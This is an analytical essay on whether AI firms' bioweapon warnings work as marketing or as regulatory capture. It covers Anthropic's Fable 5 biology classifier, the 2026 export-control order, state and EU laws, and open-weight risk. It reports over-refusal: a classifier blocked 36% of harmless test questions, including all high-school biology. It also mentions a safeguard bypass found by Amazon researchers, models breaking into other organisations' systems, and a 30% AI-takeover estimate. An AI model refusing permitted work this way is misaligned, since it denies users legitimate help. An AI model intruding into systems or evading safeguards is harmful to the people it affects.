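Here α is the share's usual daily change when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose Anthropic's shares rise by 3% on the day it publishes a bioweapon warning, while the market rises by 1%. If α is zero and β is 1.5, the expected rise is 1.5%, and the remaining 1.5 percentage points are the abnormal return.

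The change in a company's share price on the day of a single warning can't show whether the warning had an effect, because share prices also move for reasons that nobody can identify. If these unexplained movements are typically 4% a day, the average over 16 warnings would have a standard error of 4 ÷ √16 = 1%, and an effect would have to be about 2% to be distinguishable from chance. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $30 billion, so a study of this size could easily miss an effect worth far more than most advertising campaigns. Detecting an effect of 1% would take about 60 warnings.

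Even a clear rise would not show that the warning caused it, because investors learn from a system card both that the model is dangerous and that it is good at coding. An event study would therefore need separate results for warnings without a new model, such as Amodei's essay, and for launches without a warning.

An experiment with buyers would be cheaper and more direct. Researchers could show several hundred purchasing managers the same description of a model, with the same test scores and price, and add a biological warning to a random half of the copies. If the managers who read the warning offered to pay more, that would be evidence that warnings help sell models, which is the step in the critics' argument that most needs support. If they offered the same or less, the critics would have to argue that the companies gain from the warnings' effect on investors, recruits or governments.

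### Blocked biology questions in Fable 5

A used-car dealer who calls a car reliable tells the buyer very little, because any dealer would say so. A two-year warranty is more convincing, because a dealer with bad cars would lose a lot of money on repairs. Economists call the warranty a costly signal, an action that makes a statement more credible because an insincere speaker would not want to take it.

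Safeguards can work the same way, but only if they cost more than the publicity they bring is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs a company C and brings it publicity worth P, and a sincere company also values the harm prevented at H. An insincere company will adopt the safeguard only if P is greater than C, while a sincere one will adopt it if P + H is greater than C. If P is greater than C, both will adopt it, so the safeguard doesn't distinguish between them.

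The blocks on biology in Claude Fable 5 are the best test of this so far. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier diverted them to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

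An outside tester, seconds0, measured the effect that month with 120 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The classifier blocked 43 (36%), including every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, the more dangerous subject. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small, and Anthropic could change the classifier at any time, but the result suggests that the first version reacted more to biology in general than to danger.

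The blocks also interfered with the kind of publicity a company normally wants. A company trying to show off its strongest model would not choose to have a weaker one answer some of the test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to the weaker model. It adds that some evaluators withheld their private questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping users' prompts for 30 days.

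Researchers complained about the safeguards. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that the safeguards stopped even the simplest biological questions from reaching Fable 5. The biologist feared that if every new model had to follow the same rules, people could no longer ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and might have all their questions refused just for being interested in biology.

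On 7 August Anthropic announced a better classifier, which diverted about 85% fewer biology questions in the company's own tests. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and ordinary coursework with far fewer interruptions. The model still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says the same about the later Fable 5.1 on its help page.

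Anthropic clearly wants these customers. It calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and it mentions on its page about biological risk that Benchling, a laboratory software company, uses Claude. According to the anonymous biologist, Anthropic had also paid $300 million for a company with fewer than ten people. Keeping its best generally available model from drug developers for months is therefore a real sacrifice.

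The blocks on biology also almost certainly cost Anthropic less than the alternative, which was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone until it had better safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the company earned an average of about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. It has not said how much of that came from Fable 5 or how much it lost in biology. Biologists lose something too, because they have to use a weaker model, but only what the company itself gives up can be evidence of its sincerity.

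On balance, the blocks are evidence against the claim that the warnings cost little, because a company that wanted only publicity could have announced the danger and installed a classifier that rarely blocked users. But without a figure for the lost sales, nobody can say whether the blocks cost Anthropic more than it gained from its reputation for caution.

### The export-control order of June 2026

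Anthropic lost far more that month for a reason that had little to do with biology. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then used it to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also by DeepLearning.AI. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day.

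The order concerned a way around a cybersecurity safeguard, not a biological one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports Anthropic's account that the government was worried about a method of bypassing limits on tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other companies' models could find the same flaw, as could its own Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale.

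On 26 June the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem Amazon had found. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same date. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some users soon complained that it now refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks, although the biology blocks had been in place since the original launch.

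The anonymous biologist thought Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself. Shortly after Fable 5's release, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and wrote that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The biologist conceded that Amodei had not asked for export controls or suggested that Fable 5 itself was like a warhead, but argued that an alarmed government does not limit itself to the measures its advisers had in mind.

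This is plausible but hard to check, because the government never published the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, years of talk about such weapons may have made the legal argument easier. But Amodei's essay came within days of the order, and the reported trigger was Amazon's discovery. Anthropic's April warnings about hacking are also a more obvious influence than anything it had said about pathogens.

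Just Security mentions a rival explanation. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic again. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But OpenAI also had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general.

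The order therefore should not be counted as a loss caused by the bioweapon warnings. Even if it were, it would be weak evidence of sincerity, because a loss shows sincerity only if the company expected and accepted it, and nothing suggests that Anthropic expected to lose its best models three days after launch. Its later conduct is more informative. By September it knew that an alarmed government could take a product off the market, and it told investors that the controls might return, but it still announced that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known biological weapon.

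### Easier ways to advertise biology

A company can advertise its skill in biology without mentioning weapons. On its page about biological risk, Anthropic also describes how Biomni uses Claude to analyse biological data faster and to automate the design of experiments. According to *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the company has also published a test on 20 chemistry problems that compared Claude favourably with two specialist programs, ChemDraw and MestReNova. An expert the biologist consulted had found those programs disappointing, so beating them may mean little.

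Claims like these are still a much better advertisement to a drug company than a bioweapon warning. They describe something the customer wants to do, do not lead to a block on the customer's questions, and carry less risk of frightening the public or provoking a government. If the warnings were meant only to show that the models are good at biology, AI companies would have little reason to keep giving them.

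Critics can answer that the two messages reach different people. Most investors and politicians can't interpret a score on chemistry problems, but they understand the danger of a plague. Companies can also use both messages together, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it opened a biodefence plan by introducing its model for biological research.

Critics also reply that safeguards are a selling point. Ortutay writes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and Inquisitr quotes Amodei talking about being "obsessed with safety" just before he rang the stock exchange's opening bell. A bank that buys Claude to write software loses nothing when the model refuses to discuss viruses, and its managers may feel safer with a cautious supplier. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic can also offer approved scientists several Claude models, including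 Mythos, with looser limits on biology than ordinary customers get.

This answer is probably right about some customers, but it changes the charge. The original claim was that warnings attract customers by making a model look powerful, whereas this one is that caution attracts them by making the supplier look dependable. A supplier that wants to look dependable has a reason to stress how well its safeguards work. Anthropic instead told investors that its safeguards were incomplete, and admitted in September that they had let toxin research through. Critics can combine the two claims, since a company can advertise both a danger and its protection against it, as burglar-alarm companies do. But if critics count every sacrifice as disguised advertising, no evidence could count against their charge.

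Critics have a harder time showing that the warnings help companies sell to governments. In February 2026, Nolan reports, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the limits the company placed on military use. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. But the limits concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a government might well prefer a supplier that blocks help with pathogens. Contracts and tender documents would show whether any government or large company has asked for biological safeguards or paid more to get them.

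## Do the rules that the warnings supported favour large companies?

A developer could profit from a law that its bioweapon warnings supported, even if the warnings won it no customers. Yandle's bootleggers cared more about a law's details than its purpose, so the charge should be checked against who has to comply, who is exempt, and whether a developer that publishes its weights could comply at all. The companies' lobbying is a second check, because a company that wants a barrier against its rivals should support bills that would create one.

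### Licensing proposals in 2023

A licensing requirement fits the capture charge best, because a company without a licence cannot sell its models. Nine days after Altman suggested licensing to the Senate in May 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a plan to require licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined an independent body that would license the developers of models like GPT-4. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the idea at a hearing. The outline did not exempt small companies or open-weight models.

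ITIF recalls that legislators who wanted a federal agency with broad powers over AI developers cited biological threats as a main concern. Congress never passed a licensing law, and the later rules look quite different from the 2023 proposals, though someone who had read only those proposals could reasonably have found the capture charge convincing.

### Biden's order and the review of open weights

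President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required reports instead of licences. A company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

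Outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the general threshold was above the best models of the day. A small firm could reach the biological threshold. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. The part of the order that owed most to the fear of bioweapons therefore applied to biologists, who were not competing with ChatGPT.

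The order did not exempt open-weight models from reporting. Andreessen, LeCun and others wrote to Biden within days to complain about its effect on open-source AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Biden had also told the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict open-weight models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected more than 300 public comments and reported in July 2024. Biological weapons were among the main dangers it considered. The agency asked what open-weight models added to existing risks, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence in case it needed to act later.

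The NTIA report is strong evidence that the alleged regulatory capture did not happen. The White House took the biological warnings seriously and had asked specifically about open weights, and some experts wanted a ban. This was the most likely moment for the 2023 warnings to produce a restriction on open models, but the department declined to recommend one.

### SB 1047

California's legislature came closer to a binding rule when it passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause "critical harms". The first harm listed was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered companies that adapted such a model, but only if they spent more than $10 million and used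 a large amount of computing power to do so.

Open-weight developers worried that courts would hold them responsible for what other people did with altered copies of their models. The bill at first required developers to be able to shut a model down, which they cannot do to a copy on someone else's computer. Legislators therefore limited that duty to copies the developer still controlled, but the question of liability remained.

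OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including dropping a new state agency and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei still describes his feelings about the bill as mixed. He writes that rules drafted too early risked imposing "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers.

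That is a notable retreat from his 2023 position, when he asked the Senate to require tests before release. It is also hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out competitors, because the bill would have put costs on companies that could spend $100 million on a single model, and Anthropic, one of those companies, asked for less enforcement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He therefore rejected the bill partly because it left small companies alone, which counts against the criticism that AI safety bills crush them.

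### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety policies, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

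The statute, which appears in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers harm from a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general model such as those behind chatbots). This is close to the baseline Anthropic chose for its safeguards in 2025, and neither baseline takes into account what competitors' models already tell people.

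The California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups, and no AI companies, as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked him to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of state requirements.

Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits from the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Audits would have cost the large developers money and given the public a check on what those developers publish, so dropping them is a better example of corrosive capture, the weakening of rules in an industry's favour, than of a barrier to newcomers. But nobody has shown that a developer got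 the requirement removed.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through biological weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, exempts universities doing research, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass RAISE, SB 53 and a law in Illinois. Andreessen Horowitz opposed RAISE.

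SB 1047, RAISE and SB 53 applied only to large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The exemption of smaller developers matters more to the capture charge than anything the companies said about their motives.

### Who has to obey SB 53

According to ZwillGen, a law firm, some of SB 53's duties apply to every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Others apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also took in more than $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

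The table applies the two tests to three invented developers and to Anthropic.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue in the previous year | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up adapting a small open-weight model | 10²² operations | $20 million | None |
| University training its own model | 10²⁴ operations | None | None |
| Large open-weight developer | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | $2 billion | All of them, but it may publish its weights |
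| Anthropic | Enough that it treats itself as covered | $4.6 billion in 2025 | All of them |

A company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could meet the first test but not the second. It would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. ZwillGen's list of the report's contents starts with a website address, a way to contact the developer, the release date and the languages the model supports. Preparing the report would take a few days at most. The wording is less clear about a small firm that adapts someone else's model if that model was already above 10²⁶ operations, but on the strictest reading the firm might owe a similar report.

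The law is also easier on open weights than its critics feared. Large developers have to describe how they protect their "unreleased" weights against theft, so a company that publishes its weights breaks no rule by doing so. Many well-known open models also fall below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and DeepSeek's V3 took about a tenth of that.

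The revenue test is so high that Anthropic would have escaped the heavier duties if the law had come into force a year earlier, in January 2025. The company took in $386 million in 2024.

So SB 53 does not protect Anthropic from start-ups. It might help Anthropic against large rivals that had published less, the version of the charge that a former congressional staffer made to Wei and colleagues. But those rivals include Meta and Musk's xAI, which can afford the paperwork.

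### The European code

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It lists four systemic risks that they must assess, and the first is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

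Developers of free, open-weight models are excused from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the European threshold for systemic risk but outside SB 53. A firm that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and almost no one who adapts a large model uses that much.

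The code applies something like the idea of marginal risk to security. Signatories do not have to guard a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model, so smaller developers avoid paying for security that would not make anyone safer.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, as did Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models whose co-founder had lobbied against parts of the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, but the duties in the Act still apply to it.

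The European rule comes closest of the binding rules to what critics fear, because it makes a large open-weight developer assess a danger that it cannot fully control after release. Even so, the split between companies that signed and those that refused did not match the split between hosted and open models.

### Amodei's proposal for a regulator

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for much more. He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. His main evidence was about hacking. He presented Mythos Preview as proof that the dangers had arrived, and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

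Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that Anthropic would again be accused of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing". He wrote that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real.

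The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that trained a large model on a budget of $200 million would be exempt. Every covered company would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see unredacted reports and could publish criticism.

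Several provisions would hurt Anthropic along with its rivals. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Complying with federal law would not make a company immune from lawsuits in the states. An agency could assign evaluators at random to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Congress could override state laws only by passing a law at least as strict as the framework, and only on the specific subjects that law regulated.

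OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI specified how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than it specified the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. Freedom from state laws is worth money to every large developer. A company that wanted federal law mainly for protection from state laws would write a proposal like that, but so might a company that found the technical parts harder to write.

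Two clauses in Anthropic's framework deserve more suspicion than they have received. One would create channels for covered developers to tell the government and one another about "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The other would relax antitrust law so that developers and governments could share intelligence about biological and similar threats. Both have a good safety reason, since a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards and an attacker blocked by one company may try another. But distillation is also one of the main ways small developers catch up with large ones, and antitrust law exists partly because competitors who meet to discuss safety may also collude.

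The framework never mentions open-weight models, but it could put them at a disadvantage. An evaluator would have to judge a model's danger "as deployed", taking its safeguards into account. Since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, the same model could pass the evaluation as a hosted product and fail it as an open one. In extreme cases the agency could also order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which Meta could not do with weights it had published.

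Anthropic's plan might therefore amount to a ban on large open-weight developers releasing their most dangerous models, which would help Anthropic. But a smaller developer could still publish exactly the same weights, which is a strange gap whether the purpose was to get rid of open competitors or to prevent bioweapons. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

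### Federal review and the White House accord

The Trump administration chose a lighter and more secretive approach. In early June 2026 the president signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. On 4 August officials previewed the framework for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, though officials said they were considering whether to include them.

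The government did not publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers and other critics saw the arrangement as licensing in practice, and feared that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent the president a coalition letter asking him to release the framework.

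The smaller developers had a good complaint, because a company that helps to preview an unpublished rule gets a chance to prepare that other companies don't. An established firm could gain from this secrecy even if the rule itself were fair. However, the exemption for open weights went against the interests of the companies that previewed the rule, which mostly sell hosted models.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control they agreed to: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. The first layer covers biological and chemical threats alongside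 cybersecurity. The immediate reason for the accord was a series of incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' systems, so biology played a small part in it.

The accord created no legal duties. It does not specifically address open weights, which most of its signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published. In December the companies agreed on some dates. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports that they have until the end of the year to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and until 31 January to adopt minimum standards, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), says that the companies "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by 31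 January.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, was pleased that the companies were "accepting responsibility". His satisfaction is a little odd, because the accord could let these companies write the rules for everyone else. Six of the richest AI companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which the document says the government may eventually turn into law. For now the accord binds nobody outside the six, and it looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation than to use it against competitors.

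### The contrast with DNA screening

The June 2026 open letter on synthetic DNA is the clearest request to come out of the biological warnings, and its burden would fall on an industry other than AI. Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026) described technology companies and biotechnology experts asking for stronger regulation. A start-up training a chatbot would pay nothing, whether or not it published the model's weights.

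The established DNA suppliers are the most likely to gain commercially, if anyone does. Several of them formed a consortium in 2009 whose members already screen orders voluntarily, so a law requiring screening would make their cheaper competitors pay a cost that members have long accepted. A cynic could also say that AI companies are asking another industry to pay for a danger that their own products increase. That criticism is fair, but it is different from the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic asked for the same screening in its framework, alongside duties for AI developers.

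### What compliance costs

Published estimates of how much work compliance would take are few and rough. When the Commerce Department proposed regular reporting under Biden's order in 2024, it expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and require about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. Agencies have some reason to understate the work their own rules require.

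Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank funded by donors, used several AI models to estimate how long a company would take to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. This is an unusual method, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would not drive such a company out of business.

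The most disputed figures concern the European AI Act. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the same organisation as ITIF and has technology companies among its supporters, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The estimate relied on a study funded by the European Commission, and researchers behind that study objected that the Center had misread their work. Both sides were discussing uses such as software for hiring or lending, not the testing of chatbots for biological risk, so their dispute doesn't show whether the rules that the bioweapon warnings supported favour large companies.

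None of these estimates includes an outside evaluation of the kind Anthropic proposed or a laboratory trial. Those would cost far more than paperwork, and the public would learn more about whether the warnings are true from them than from the other requirements.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The large developers have mostly lobbied against strict rules, which is not what we would expect if they shared an interest in having them. Documents Time published in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, showed that OpenAI had earlier urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Three months later it warned that its next models might help novices make biological weapons.

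Google also tests its models for biological risk and has reported that some were approaching its thresholds, and it too fought SB 1047. A company can believe without contradiction that a danger is real and that a particular bill is bad. But a company that issues warnings to get laws passed does not usually try to stop those laws.

Anthropic's behaviour fits the capture charge more closely, though only since 2025. It supported the state transparency laws, and Amodei argued publicly against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal from a budget bill.

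The companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light, uniform federal rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate groups to support industry-friendly candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

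The gift to Public First Action also raises doubts about how independent some of Anthropic's allies are. Brad Carson, a former congressman, helps to lead Public First and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which asked Trump to publish the review framework. Amodei thanks Carson in his June essay for commenting on a draft. None of this is improper, and the group asked in its letter for openness that smaller developers also wanted. But the group is not an uninvolved outsider when it supports Anthropic's policies.

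A critic could reply that each donor backed the side that served its own business. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that dislike regulation, and Anthropic sells a product that strict rules would suit. That may well be true, but it would mean that the AI industry has no single interest. It also does not easily explain OpenAI, whose business resembles Anthropic's but whose president donated to the other side.

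### Did the rules restrict open-weight models?

No American rule that followed the biological warnings has forbidden developers to publish a model's weights. An export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 came closest to regulating weights, but it applied to the secret weights of advanced hosted models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have kept releasing powerful models that Americans can download.

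OpenAI itself released two open-weight models in August 2025, weeks after treating ChatGPT agent as a High biological risk. Before the release, it removed some hazardous material from the training data, then retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at harmful biology, to see what an attacker could do with it. Even this version did not reach the High level. The release counts against the idea that OpenAI was using the biological danger to discredit open weights.

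Developers have also held back model weights when no law required it. Zuckerberg, long the best-known defender of open weights among heads of large companies, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it released. Warnings might influence such decisions, but so might the wish to sell a good model instead of giving it away.

The politics have, if anything, moved towards open models. In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) reports that the letter appeared as Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. The copy published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on "one frontier AI model". Three years earlier Microsoft had wanted licences. Nvidia had an obvious interest in open models, because many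 of the companies running them have no chips of their own and buy Nvidia's. Huang said in January that open models produced a quarter of all AI-generated text.

A ban on Chinese models would restrict open weights far more than anything described so far, and would help American developers that sell hosted models. But it would apply based on where a model was made, regardless of how well the model could answer questions about viruses.

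### How much harm could unrestricted release do?

Whether open weights should stay unrestricted depends on how many people a dangerous open model would kill. One of the few public estimates is in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025. The post guesses that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-guarded hosted models had that ability.

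Nearly all of those deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. The author takes COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as a typical bad pandemic, and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. The author does expect a few that bad, and calls the estimate very uncertain. Righetti's model, which makes different assumptions, gives about 12,000 additional deaths a year.

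If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. The author doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. A restriction that prevented harm on this scale would not be strong capture.

The author still advises people who worry most about AI escaping human control not to campaign against such releases. Open models let independent researchers study AI safety, and the author thinks the chance of AI taking over is so high (about 30%) that even a modest reduction in it could save more lives than the bioweapons would take. A commenter answered that safety researchers hardly used the largest open models and did most of their work on small ones. If so, developers could publish the small models and withhold the dangerous ones without much harm to safety research.

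Another commenter found it suspicious that leading AI companies, and employees with large stakes in them, all seemed to agree that open-source AI was deadly, but OpenAI's releases and Meta's lobbying show that they do not all agree. A better objection is that the estimate applies only once models pass the threshold. The author thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 had passed it by mid-2025, and the laboratory trial that summer suggests that models at the time helped beginners less than many experts had expected.

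The author also proposes measures that would let open-weight developers keep operating. Proper screening of DNA orders might remove most of the risk from amateurs. Leaving dangerous virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds, although a determined person could put the virology back. An open-weight developer could at least obey a rule requiring such filtering. Anthropic asks for DNA screening in its framework but does not mention filtering.
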